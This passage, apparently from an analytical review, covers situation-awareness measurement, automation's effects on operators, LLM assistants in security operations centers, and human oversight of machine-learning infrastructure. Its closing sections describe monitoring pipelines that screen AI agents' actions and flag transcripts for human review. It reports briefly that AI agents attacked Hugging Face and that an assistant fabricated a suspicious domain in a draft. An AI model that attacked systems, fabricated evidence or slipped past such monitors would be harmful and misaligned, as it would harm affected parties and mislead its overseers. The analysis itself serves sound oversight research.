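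Freezing the task also seems to do less harm than asking questions while it runs. None of 11 studies found that SAGAT hurt performance or raised workload, whereas six of 15 found such an effect for SPAM, which is meant to avoid the freeze. This is probably because participants have to answer SPAM's questions while still doing the task. These studies don't settle whether the questions in a freeze change what people pay attention to afterward.

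Moens and colleagues caution that all the evidence they cite for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. Her reviews summarize more than 200 studies by many different researchers, which makes this less worrying, but a reviewer still decides which studies count as having used the technique as intended. SAGAT also fits her three-level model closely, and researchers often judge other tools by whether they agree with SAGAT, so a tool that measures something else about awareness will look worse than it is.

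Bakdash and colleagues object to the statistics behind the claim that SAGAT scores predict performance. They argue that a review of studies can overestimate a correlation if it includes only statistically significant results. Suppose the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.2, and many studies measure it with 25 participants each. With so few people, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be significant. A reviewer who averages only the significant positive results will therefore report a correlation at least twice the true value.

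The evidence on reliability (whether a technique gives consistent results) is limited and mixed. One study of nursing students found an internal consistency between 0.37 and 0.72, where researchers usually want at least 0.70. So there is fairly strong evidence that SAGAT responds to a better display, but weaker evidence that a higher score identifies the person who will handle an incident better.

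### Tests on cyber defenders

Student network-defense competitions let researchers study many defenders at once and compare them by score. For *Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work*, Malviya, Fink and colleagues (2011) collected data on awareness and workload at a regional college competition on the US Pacific coast. They expected awareness to predict the competition score but found a weak correlation. *Gamification for Measuring Cyber Security Situational Awareness* (Fink, Best and colleagues, 2013) describes data collection at the same competition as a proof of concept for further research.

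Noise in either measurement weakens the observed correlation, so awareness may matter more than a weak correlation suggests. If the true correlation were 0.5, and the awareness measure and competition score had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the researchers would on average observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.30. A team's competition score also depends on skills other than awareness, such as repairing servers quickly.

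Evangelopoulou and Johnson built a private network, attacked it with scripts and had participants monitor it while answering questions. The scripts flooded the network with traffic, intercepted messages and guessed passwords. Participants could read log files, inspect traffic with Wireshark, or watch Logstalgia, which shows requests to a web server as balls in a game of table tennis. Evangelopoulou and Johnson left out automatic intrusion detection because they thought it would lower participants' awareness. Afterward, participants answered the same questions about an old log file so the researchers could see how much the stress of live work had affected them.

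Evangelopoulou and Johnson planned to rate each participant's awareness as high, medium or low based on the correctness and speed of their answers, and to compare postgraduate students with professional analysts. They left the results to a companion paper.

The researchers rejected SAGAT because a freeze might alert participants to an attack, but their own questions could do the same. One set covers whether the network is normal and whether traffic is higher than usual, which reveals little about an attack. The next covers who is attacking and how serious the attack is, so even a participant who had noticed nothing would start looking for an attacker. Asking the same questions during quiet periods would help, because participants would learn that a question about an attack doesn't mean there is one.

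Nikolov and colleagues plan to use SAGAT on analysts in two simulated attacks, one by an outsider who gets in through a fraudulent email and one by a disgruntled employee who copies company data and then tries blackmail. They propose five freezes, with 15 to 20 questions in each freeze of the outsider attack. That is more than Moens and colleagues recommend, and some of the questions are doubtful measures of awareness. To test perception, analysts would have to recall exactly when the email arrived, which any of them could look up. One projection question asks what to include in the incident report, which tests knowledge of procedure more than expectations about the attack. The questions on backdoors that may still be open are much better, because an open backdoor affects what the intruder can do next.

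Other work aims to make such tests easier to build. Rajivan (2011) created CyberCog, a simulation of an analyst's job that records the data needed to measure individual and team awareness. *Development of Situation Awareness Measurement for Cybersecurity Professionals* (Schuster, Fausett and colleagues) proposes deriving measures from a simulated ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Researchers could then develop and test measures without a company's confidential data.

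Few of these tests have involved professionals, and none have involved on-call engineers. *Measuring Expert and Novice Performance Within Computer Security Incident Response Teams* reports preliminary findings from two pilot studies with novice and professional teams. Moosmann and colleagues also tested professionals, in their case SOC employees, but they tested verdicts on single alarms, not awareness of a changing situation. The only link with performance in any of this work is a weak one that Malviya and colleagues found among students.

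### Live work, lookups and missing answers

Analysts in a security operations center (SOC) can't pause a real attack to fill in a questionnaire. Salmon and colleagues faced a similar problem in military command, where they wanted to measure the situation awareness of individuals and teams across several sites in real time. They judged all 17 techniques they reviewed inadequate and recommended combining several.

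Moens and colleagues mention that questions are less conspicuous when someone with a part in the scenario asks them. In an exercise at the retailer, a colleague playing the head of customer service could ask the engineer how many customers can't log in and whether it will get worse. Engineers expect such questions during an outage, so the questions would reveal little to them. In a real outage, managers ask them anyway and the answers stay in the chat log, so a researcher could score them later without interrupting anyone. However, people may sound surer to a manager than they are.

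Analysts also look facts up instead of remembering them. The retailer's analyst has no reason to memorize the number of failed logins when the SIEM will show it in seconds. If a researcher blanks her screens and asks for the number, she may do badly even though remembering it hardly matters to her work. Nikolov and colleagues warn that if the screens stay on, as in SPAM, the test may measure how well she can look things up.

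Which of these tests is better depends on what awareness is. Endsley's model places it in the person's mind, which favors testing with blank screens. Edgar and colleagues draw on a "situated" view, in which people keep part of their awareness in displays and notes and so need to know where to look. In this view, quick lookups are part of awareness. Moens and colleagues conclude that no measure is neutral between such theories and advise researchers to say which theory they are using.

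Questions about things that no screen shows avoid much of the difficulty. For example, a researcher could ask the engineer whether logins will recover if he stops the autoscaler, which his dashboard does not show. Other good questions test whether people know there is something to look up. The researcher could ask the night analyst at the start of his shift to list what he needs to check before morning.

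All these tests are scored against correct answers, which are often missing for real intrusions. Simulated attacks come with answers, but their background traffic may lack the oddities of a real network. Exercises with human attackers fall between these two, because the organizers have to track what both sides are doing. At a NATO-led exercise in 2010, the defending teams, the observers and the people running the game all needed cyber situation awareness.

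Mistakes in the answer key make people look less aware than they are. Suppose the organizers mark 4 of the 40 statements about captured servers wrongly, two in each direction, because they didn't notice that some of their attacks had failed. An analyst who knows the true state of every server will then accept 18 of the 20 statements marked true and 2 of the 20 marked false. Her d′ will be about 2.56 and her score 90 percent, although she made no mistakes.

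### Times to detect and repair

Salmon and colleagues consider performance a poor substitute for measuring awareness directly. Incident detection and repair times are convenient to use because companies already record them, but they measure performance. The retailer's hurried engineer, for example, made the repair very quickly but had the wrong explanation for the incident.

At Cloudflare, the figures depend heavily on which events mark the start and end of the count. The time to detect was 26 minutes counted from the database change, but 11 or three minutes counted from the two times the company gives for the first errors. The repair took about three hours counted until most traffic was flowing, and more than five and a half counted until the last service recovered. None of these figures shows that engineers suspected an attack. The time to detect also doesn't measure a person's perception,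 because an automated test detected the problem first.

Average repair times over many incidents are no more informative about awareness, and they vary a lot by chance because a few incidents last far longer than the rest. Suppose a company has 50 incidents a year, which take an hour to repair on average with a standard deviation of 90 minutes. It then buys a display that shortens every incident by 10 percent, so the average should fall by six minutes. The standard error of the difference between two years is √(90² / 50 + 81² / 50) ≈ 17 minutes. Even though the display works, there is about a 36 percent chance that the average repair time will rise.

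Even with a useless display, the average would fall by at least six minutes about 37 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the display that works. The company would need about 3,200 incidents before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the real improvement at the usual level of significance. At 50 incidents a year, that would take 64 years before the change and 64 after it. Štěpán Davidovič, a reliability engineer at Google, has made the same argument against average repair times, using simulations based on records of real incidents.

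A further problem is that security teams can calculate a time to detect only for intrusions they have found. Suppose a SOC finds ten intrusions in a year, each after five days. The next year it again finds ten after five days each, but its analysts have learned to search old records and also find two intruders who have been inside for 200 days. The average time to detect rises from 5 days to (10 × 5 + 2 × 200) / 12 = 37.5 days. A manager who judged the analysts by that average would conclude that they had become much worse, even though they now know more about their network.

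## Automation and AI assistants: what they do to operators' awareness

Automation can make work faster and more accurate while reducing operators' awareness of their systems. Human factors researchers measured this loss in other fields long before AI assistants reached security operations centers.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who watch automation do a task, instead of doing it themselves, tend to struggle when the automation fails. Endsley separates two difficulties: noticing the failure and working out what state the system is in. If the retailer's autoscaler silently stopped adding login servers, the engineer would first have to notice, then find out how many servers were running and how many the service needed.

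Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Some participants made every decision themselves, some got advice from the program, and some only watched it decide. Then the program failed and participants had to continue without it.

After the program failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make decisions, and this slowness was associated with lower situation awareness. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as people who did the task by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant, which is level 2 awareness. The loss was smaller among people who had kept more control.

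Weaker vigilance, too much trust in the program or poorer feedback could all have caused this. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a program choose a route can see that a road is blocked without working out what that implies, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to see how such effects depend on the degree of automation. Automation can gather information, analyze it, choose an action or carry the action out. Its degree rises as it takes over later stages or does more within a stage. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people's awareness and performance after a failure got worse. This harm was most likely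 once the automation moved from analyzing information to choosing actions.

This trade-off can still favor automation. Suppose a team repairs 100 faults a year by hand at 30 minutes each, which takes 50 hours. Automation then repairs 98 of them in a minute each, but the other two take four hours each because the engineers are out of practice. The total falls to 9.6 hours. But those two outages are each eight times as long as before, and customers may forgive 100 short outages more readily than two long ones.

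Individual experiments don't all fit the pattern. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber found that people recovered worse from a failure when automation had been carrying out the actions, but had higher awareness when the automation selected among the options. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. Large software services are probably complex in this sense, so the size of the trade-off in on-call work is an open question.

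### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out servers and databases, and many other companies' services run on them. Its DynamoDB database depends on DNS, the system that turns a name into the network addresses of machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and similar services in each region and changes them constantly as machines fail or join, which people could hardly do by hand. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the automation that does this work deleted the addresses it was meant to maintain:

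1. A program called the Planner regularly writes plans for where to send traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.
2. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
3. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
4. The delayed Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
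5. The second Enactor deleted that old plan. All of DynamoDB's addresses for the region disappeared, and the records were left in a state that no Enactor could update.

People then had to take over. All times are US Pacific, on the night of 19 October and the following day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers have traced the outage to the DNS records |
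| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes have restored internal tools that the engineers need |
| 2:25 a.m. | The DNS records are back |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the programs that manage servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers start to launch again |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | Server launches are back to normal |
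| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

The repair at 2:25 fixed the original fault but did not end the outage. The programs that manage AWS's physical servers hold a lease on each one and have to renew it every few minutes. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the programs tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, much like the retailer's login retries. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, and the engineers tried several remedies before reaching one that worked after an hour and 49 minutes, longer than they had taken to trace the original fault.

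Later that morning, automatic failover, which normally protects customers by taking broken equipment out of use, began removing equipment that worked. New servers were joining before their network settings had reached them, so they alternately failed and passed health checks. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers switched the failover off two hours and 44 minutes later. To do that safely, they had to understand that a failed check no longer meant a server was broken.

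AWS reports when engineers acted but not what they believed, so its account can't show how much awareness they had lost. They may have taken 50 minutes to trace the fault to DNS because they had poor mental models of the automation, because the problem was hard or because their tools were damaged. The account does show that, when they took over from the automation, engineers had to work out the state of three systems that normally run without intervention, and that they had no procedure to follow for one of them.

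### Assistants in working SOCs

The newest automation in SOCs uses large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ronal Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC put to GPT-4 over ten months. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 percent of those queries were about understanding commands. Analysts mostly wanted help making sense of evidence and kept the decisions for themselves. An analyst who learns what an unfamiliar command does may well understand an alert better, but the queries don't show what analysts knew afterward.

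*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC and built an assistant called the Companion. It searches the SOC's tools for the machines, addresses and people involved in an alert, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It cannot change any system. Between late April and July 2026, six experienced analysts used it to investigate 108 tickets.

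The analysts reused at least part of the draft's text on 91 percent of tickets. They agreed with its verdict on 67 percent and kept its recommendation on 69 percent, so they apparently still made their own judgments. Of 40 alerts that the Companion labelled uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those came from one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which connect a program on a private machine to the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the Companion had no tool to look that up.

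The analysts' disagreements with the Companion are evidence that they thought for themselves, but nobody checked the verdicts independently, so we don't know whether the analysts were right. On 26 tickets, they also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty. They may have had good reason, but a colleague who later reads one of those reports won't know there was any doubt.

Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so that analysts could see that a result was genuine, and by the last four weeks analysts were using it on 48 percent of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots let analysts confirm what a search returned, but analysts would notice that the Companion had skipped a search it should have made only if they had some idea of what to look for.

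One of the Companion's drafts included a fabricated suspicious domain name, which an analyst caught by asking where the name came from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts remained vigilant. But one catch doesn't show how many fabrications went unnoticed, and analysts sent further messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets. The three heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. The researchers estimate that the Companion saved 30 to 50 percent of the time, based partly on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand.

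*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month study at a multinational company that involved some of the same researchers. Eighteen participants helped develop tools that write log searches, find machines that have stopped reporting and draft explanations of security incidents. The analysts were skeptical at first but kept using the tools and treated the output as provisional. One new recruit used the explanation tool to start investigations. Using the tool this way could teach beginners what a good explanation looks like, but it could also mean they rarely have to think of one themselves.

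### Over-reliance

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners in 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. They asked each to rate five risks of using LLMs, including invented facts and leaked data. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer could let an attack through. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check an LLM's output.

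They blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure, fatigue, a weaker sense of responsibility, and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. One SOC manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had been working well, then skip another, with the LLM gradually making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

Such a habit would be hard to resist because checking would so rarely turn up a mistake. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is a real attack and an assistant wrongly dismisses one attack in five. Then only about one in 5,000 of its "benign" verdicts is wrong. An analyst who carefully checks 40 of them a day will work for 125 days, or roughly six months, on average before finding a mistake, and until then every check will seem like a waste of time. She may also overlook the mistake when it comes, since Sawyer and colleagues' volunteers missed more signals when signals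 were rare.

The interviews recorded opinions and did not measure how often analysts fail to check an LLM's output. Thurner and colleagues also chose the five risks themselves, which they acknowledge may have made the risks seem more important to the participants. Some practitioners thought only experts could reliably spot an LLM's errors, yet LLMs are supposed to help beginners most. This problem deserves a proper test.

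LLM summaries can leave out information that analysts need to check. In an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, which Banstola and colleagues summarize, 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that the LLM wrote alone often omitted critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts wrote with the LLM's help took less effort and were easier to read. An analyst who relies on a summary with a missing detail has a gap at level 1, so she can't use that detail in her reasoning.

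### Two controlled tests

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that had learned from simulated analysts how to pick out the most relevant information about an alert. The 13 participants classified four alerts in each of three conditions, and only one had ever used an intrusion detection system.

| Condition | Correct | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
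| All the information, no assistant | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only what the assistant selected | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| The assistant's selection, which participants could change | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

Each condition covered 52 classifications, so the improvement from 65.4 to 86.5 percent amounts to 11 more correct answers. Seven of those were for one difficult kind of alert, which nobody classified correctly without the assistant. Letting participants change the selection brought no improvement, but they always did that condition last and may have been tired.

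Participants in the most successful condition saw less of the evidence. They judged the alerts better than people with no assistant did, but they would have known less if asked about the information the assistant left out. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy, time, confidence, trust and mental effort, so their results can't show whether participants understood the alerts better or had fewer chances to make mistakes.

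In January 2024, Edelman, Bono and colleagues reported a randomized trial that Microsoft ran of its own product, Copilot for Security. The company has advertised that experienced analysts were 22 percent faster and 7 percent more accurate with it. Ndichu and colleagues class the trial, like the study of 3,090 queries, as evidence from vendors or preprints. An average gain in accuracy doesn't show how people did on the questions that Copilot got wrong. For evaluating LLM assistants, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring invented facts, investigation time, workload and resistance to manipulation, but they don't include awareness.

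### Agents that diagnose outages

An AI agent that investigates outages searches the telemetry, decides what to look at next and names a cause. OpenRCA, a benchmark that Xu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests agents on 335 failures from three business software systems. The agent must identify facts such as which component failed, when and why. The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5, solved 11 percent of the cases. Claude 3.5 dates from 2024 and newer models may do far better, so the score is a poor guide to current agents' abilities.

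A benchmark like this compares the agent's answer with a known cause, but an engineer in the middle of an outage doesn't yet know the cause. Even if an agent is right in eight outages out of ten, the engineer needs her own understanding of the system to recognize the two wrong answers. At the retailer, an agent might attribute the outage to the 13:20 release because so many past outages followed a release. The hurried engineer already believed the release was the cause, so he would probably have taken the agent's answer as confirmation and rolled back even sooner.

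The interviews with on-call engineers in *ARGUS* can show whether people find a diagnosis tool useful, but not whether it helps them understand an outage better.

### Whether assistants free attention or replace comprehension

None of these studies of AI assistants and agents measured situation awareness with probes.

| Study | People | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| The 3,090 queries | 45 analysts | What analysts asked |
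| Banstola and colleagues | 6 analysts | Reuse of drafts, agreement and time |
| Hahn and colleagues | 18 participants | Opinions and continued use |
| Thurner and colleagues | 25 practitioners | Opinions on uses and risks |
| Kramer and colleagues | 18 analysts | Quality of summaries and effort |
| Singh and colleagues | 13 people, 12 new to intrusion detection systems | Accuracy, time, confidence, trust and mental effort |
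| Microsoft's trial | Security analysts | Speed and accuracy |
| OpenRCA | None | The agent's accuracy |

One argument for assistants is that they could free analysts' time for investigation. At the university SOC, analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and only a small part making judgments. One analyst there said the Companion "makes time for going more in depth on the ticket." If analysts do use the time that way, their comprehension should improve.

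In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, by contrast, participants could see the facts but understood them less well when a program made the decisions. Searching can also be part of understanding. P8, the analyst who traced a botnet's connections out of the network, chose each search to test an idea. If he had received a finished report from an assistant, he might have learned about the connections without developing the understanding that led him to them.

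Which argument is right probably depends on what the assistant does. An assistant that fetches the records an analyst asks for saves her time and leaves her to answer the question herself. A draft that comes with a verdict gives her an answer before she has formed one, and a recommended action crosses the boundary where Onnasch and colleagues found that harm became most likely. The Companion does all three. The analysts who used it had worked in the SOC for at least six months, so they already had mental models to check its drafts against. Their results are therefore encouraging for experienced analysts over a few months, but they don't show what happens to a recruit who has never worked without an assistant, or to the same analysts after three years.

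Designers have tried to keep operators thinking for themselves. ContextBuddy shows evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. Other systems delay their recommendation until the operator has had time to form a view. Singh and colleagues note that this can reduce over-reliance but may also lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice.

Thurner and colleagues propose comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without an LLM. Researchers could add probes to that design by hiding the draft after an analyst closes the retailer's ticket and asking her which accounts the attackers held, how she knew, and what the attackers would probably do next. On a later ticket, they could switch the assistant off without warning. If analysts with the assistant answered as well as those without it and took over as quickly, the assistant would have freed their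 attention. If they closed tickets faster but couldn't explain why 120 successful logins belonged to an attack, it would have replaced some of their comprehension.

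## What this research offers for overseeing machine-learning infrastructure

Machine-learning infrastructure is the clusters, schedulers, pipelines and serving systems that train, test and run AI models, including the AI agents that operate them. Research on security analysts and on-call engineers may help the people who oversee this infrastructure, depending on what they supervise and how it fails.

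### Training clusters that restart themselves

Training a large language model requires thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, to work in sync for weeks. Each chip waits for the others, so one broken chip can stop the whole job. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and restarts from the latest one after a failure.

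*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, and the other 419 came about once every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. People had to intervene significantly only three times, though Meta doesn't say how much work counts as "significant". If all three interventions followed unexpected interruptions, automation handled the other 416, or 99.3 percent.

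Other clusters need more attention from operators than Meta's, where an operator could have slept through two or three interruptions a night. For the models in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), someone had to submit a new job to the queue by hand after every error, so operators could hardly have missed an interruption.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe ByteRobust, the software that TikTok's parent company uses to keep its training jobs running. They counted incidents in 778,135 jobs over three months. By the counts in their table, 72 percent were explicit failures, which left an error message or a similar clue, and 11 percent were implicit failures, in which a job hung, slowed down or produced invalid numbers. The other 17 percent were restarts that people made on purpose to change code or data. (The paper's text gives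 slightly lower totals for both kinds of failure.)

An explicit failure typically took about a minute to detect and two to 15 minutes to locate. Implicit failures could take far longer. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one hang and more than eight hours running tests on a case of silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates wrong results without reporting an error.

ByteRobust deals with most failures in stages:

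1. It checks the network, the GPUs and the machines that hold them every 2 to 30 seconds. If a check clearly points to one machine, it evicts (removes) that machine, wakes a spare and restarts the job.
2. If no machine is clearly at fault, it stops the job and runs diagnostic tests.
3. If every test passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job.
4. If the job fails again, it returns to an earlier version of the training code.
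5. If that fails too, it reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to find the faulty one.

If only one machine is faulty, the last stage can find it in two rounds of tests, even if nobody knows what is wrong with it. For example, operators could number 24 machines from 0 to 23 and test them in six groups of four neighbors. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails, they regroup all the machines by their remainder after division by six, which puts 1, 7, 13 and 19 together. If that group fails, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both failing groups.

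Across 19 large jobs, evictions at the first stage resolved 33 percent of failures, simple restarts 23 percent, rollbacks to older code 9 percent and group tests 1 percent. Together these account for about two thirds of failures. Wan and colleagues don't give the overall share handled without people. For two jobs, they list 300 resolved incidents and the mechanism that resolved each one, but this doesn't show how many incidents the software failed to resolve.

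Slow jobs are harder for this kind of automation to handle than broken ones. Meta found that one slow GPU could hold back thousands of others while appearing to work. *TrainMover* (2024) groups such slowdowns with planned maintenance, because the job stays alive and needs an operator to adjust something. An operator who sees that the job is running may have no reason to investigate.

### Three faults behind one set of complaints

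Serving systems, which answer users' requests, can also keep running while something is wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why many users of its Claude models got worse answers in August and September of that year.

| Fault | Began | Fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | September 4, on every platform by September 18 | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
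| A wrong setting on some servers | August 25 | September 2 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code |
| A bug in the compiler, which translates code for Google's AI chips | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | The most likely next word sometimes went missing |

At level 1, engineers could see users' complaints from early August, but little else pointed to a fault. Their evaluations (standard tests of the model's answers) didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers.

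Comprehension took longer because the engineers couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. They opened an investigation only in late August. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing raised the share of requests sent to the wrong servers from 0.8 percent to 16 percent in the worst hour. Complaints jumped the same day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change. There were also three faults with different symptoms, which made it hard to find a single explanation that fit.

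Anthropic expanded its public explanation in stages. In the first version, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company blamed one faulty rollout that had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, up to August 28. The postmortem gives the same dates for the wrong server setting but adds that it affected Sonnet 4 until September 2. In its next notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on September 9, the company said it had resolved two separate bugs. Three days later, in the status-page entry *Model output quality* (2025), it added Opus 3 to the affected models and announced that engineers had found the root causes.

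Engineers made two errors of projection. They did not foresee that the load-balancing change would spread the routing fault, which nobody yet knew about. The second error involved a workaround they had added in December 2024, after finding that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug. The bug then reached users.

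The routing fault lasted 30 days before the fix, which took another 14 days to reach every platform. As with Cloudflare, the evidence is the company's own account, written after it knew the causes. The account doesn't record what any engineer believed on a particular day.

### The same pattern in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that several had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three changes:

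- **March 4:** Engineers lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks, because some users were facing very long waits. They reversed this on April 7.
- **March 26:** The program began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed it on April 10.
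- **April 16:** Engineers told the model to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. They removed the instruction on April 20.

Again the complaints looked like normal variation at first, and the engineers couldn't reproduce the faults. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the March 26 bug from staff, even when they tested versions built for the public. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use exactly the same version as the public.

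The change on March 4 was a different kind of mistake, a failure of projection. The engineers knew what they had changed and had told users about it, but they misjudged how users would weigh speed against quality. A better fault detector would not have prevented this mistake.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. The 2026 faults arose in Claude Code and related products and didn't affect the company's serving systems, so the new complaints don't show that those measures failed. But the complaints do suggest that better monitoring of one layer of a system may do little to catch faults in the layer above it.

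### Three premises

The argument for using research on analysts and on-call engineers here has three premises:

1. The people who oversee machine-learning infrastructure are supervisors of software.
2. What researchers have found about analysts and on-call engineers holds for them too.
3. Better awareness leads to better outcomes.

If all three are true, the research can help these people do their jobs better. Each premise faces a serious objection.

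The first premise fits training clusters well. Engineers set the goals, decide when the software should act and step in when it has no remedies left. At ByteDance, for example, the software takes no action on some network alerts until two arrive within five minutes, because these faults often clear on their own.

With AI agents, however, people probably no longer monitor the automation directly. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and about 50 cases a week reached people.

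Someone who reads 50 cases a week supervises the monitoring software and sees the agents only through it. This narrows the first premise but doesn't refute it. That person's situation awareness has to include what the monitoring software can miss, much as the retailer's engineer had to keep track of the autoscaler as well as the logins. Agents also do more between human interventions than before. Anthropic found that, over three months, its longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work to over 45. An agent's operator also isn't always the first to recognize its work. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realized on July 20 that the agents were its own.

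The second premise is plausible because these people have the same limits of attention and memory as anyone else, and many of them are on-call engineers. But some of the findings depend on conditions that don't hold in machine learning. An analyst can often establish whether an alert was a real attack, and an on-call engineer usually knows when an outage is over, whereas Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell for weeks whether there was a problem. Much of the experimental evidence also comes from students and volunteers. Applying it to working analysts and on-call engineers is already an extrapolation, and applying it to cluster operators is a further one.

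This objection weakens some findings more than others. The effect of base rates is arithmetic, so it applies to any detector. Habits of diagnosis, such as first trying the explanation that comes to mind most easily, have appeared in people doing quite different work and probably apply here too. Exact numbers deserve much less trust. For example, Sawyer and colleagues' suggestion of 30-minute shifts is no guide for cluster operators. Mental models may also go out of date faster in this field. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

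ByteRobust is the best objection to the third premise, because it often works better without anyone understanding the fault. When a job hangs, the software compares what the machines are doing, treats the majority as healthy and evicts the whole group containing those that differ. The group typically has eight machines, and only one or two are faulty. In one case the software evicted six machines, and training resumed long before several days of tests showed that two of them had defective chips.

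Evicting several suspect machines can waste less GPU time than leaving a whole job idle while engineers find the faulty one. If 9,600 GPUs sit idle for 90 minutes during that search, the loss is 9,600 × 1.5 = 14,400 GPU-hours. Evicting eight machines with eight GPUs each removes seven healthy machines, or 56 GPUs. If testing keeps them out of use for three days, the loss is 56 × 72 = 4,032 GPU-hours, less than a third as much. With methods like this, ByteDance kept a three-month job training productively for up to 97 percent of the time.

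The objection is strong for hardware faults, because one machine can replace another, but weaker when the machines are not the cause. ByteDance once traced a slowdown to its own diagnostic tool, which had removed a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency and unexpectedly left them running slower. If nobody had understood this, ByteDance could have kept evicting machines and testing them with the same tool indefinitely. Even when ByteRobust ends a failure by restarting with older code, people still have to find out what was wrong with the new code.

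Awareness therefore probably matters most in the few cases where the automation's remedies don't fit the problem. Suppose each of Meta's three interventions had taken six hours and better awareness had halved that. The nine hours saved would be only 0.7 percent of the 54 days, but on 16,000 GPUs they would amount to 144,000 GPU-hours. It is unclear whether better awareness would have halved the time, since the evidence that awareness scores predict performance is weak even for network defenders.

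### Reviewing 30,000 agents

Alert arithmetic transfers most easily, because it doesn't depend on who reads the alerts. Suppose 30,000 agents work around the clock, the monitoring software raises one flag per 1,000 agent-hours and a person needs ten minutes to review a flag:

- 30,000 × 24 = 720,000 agent-hours a day
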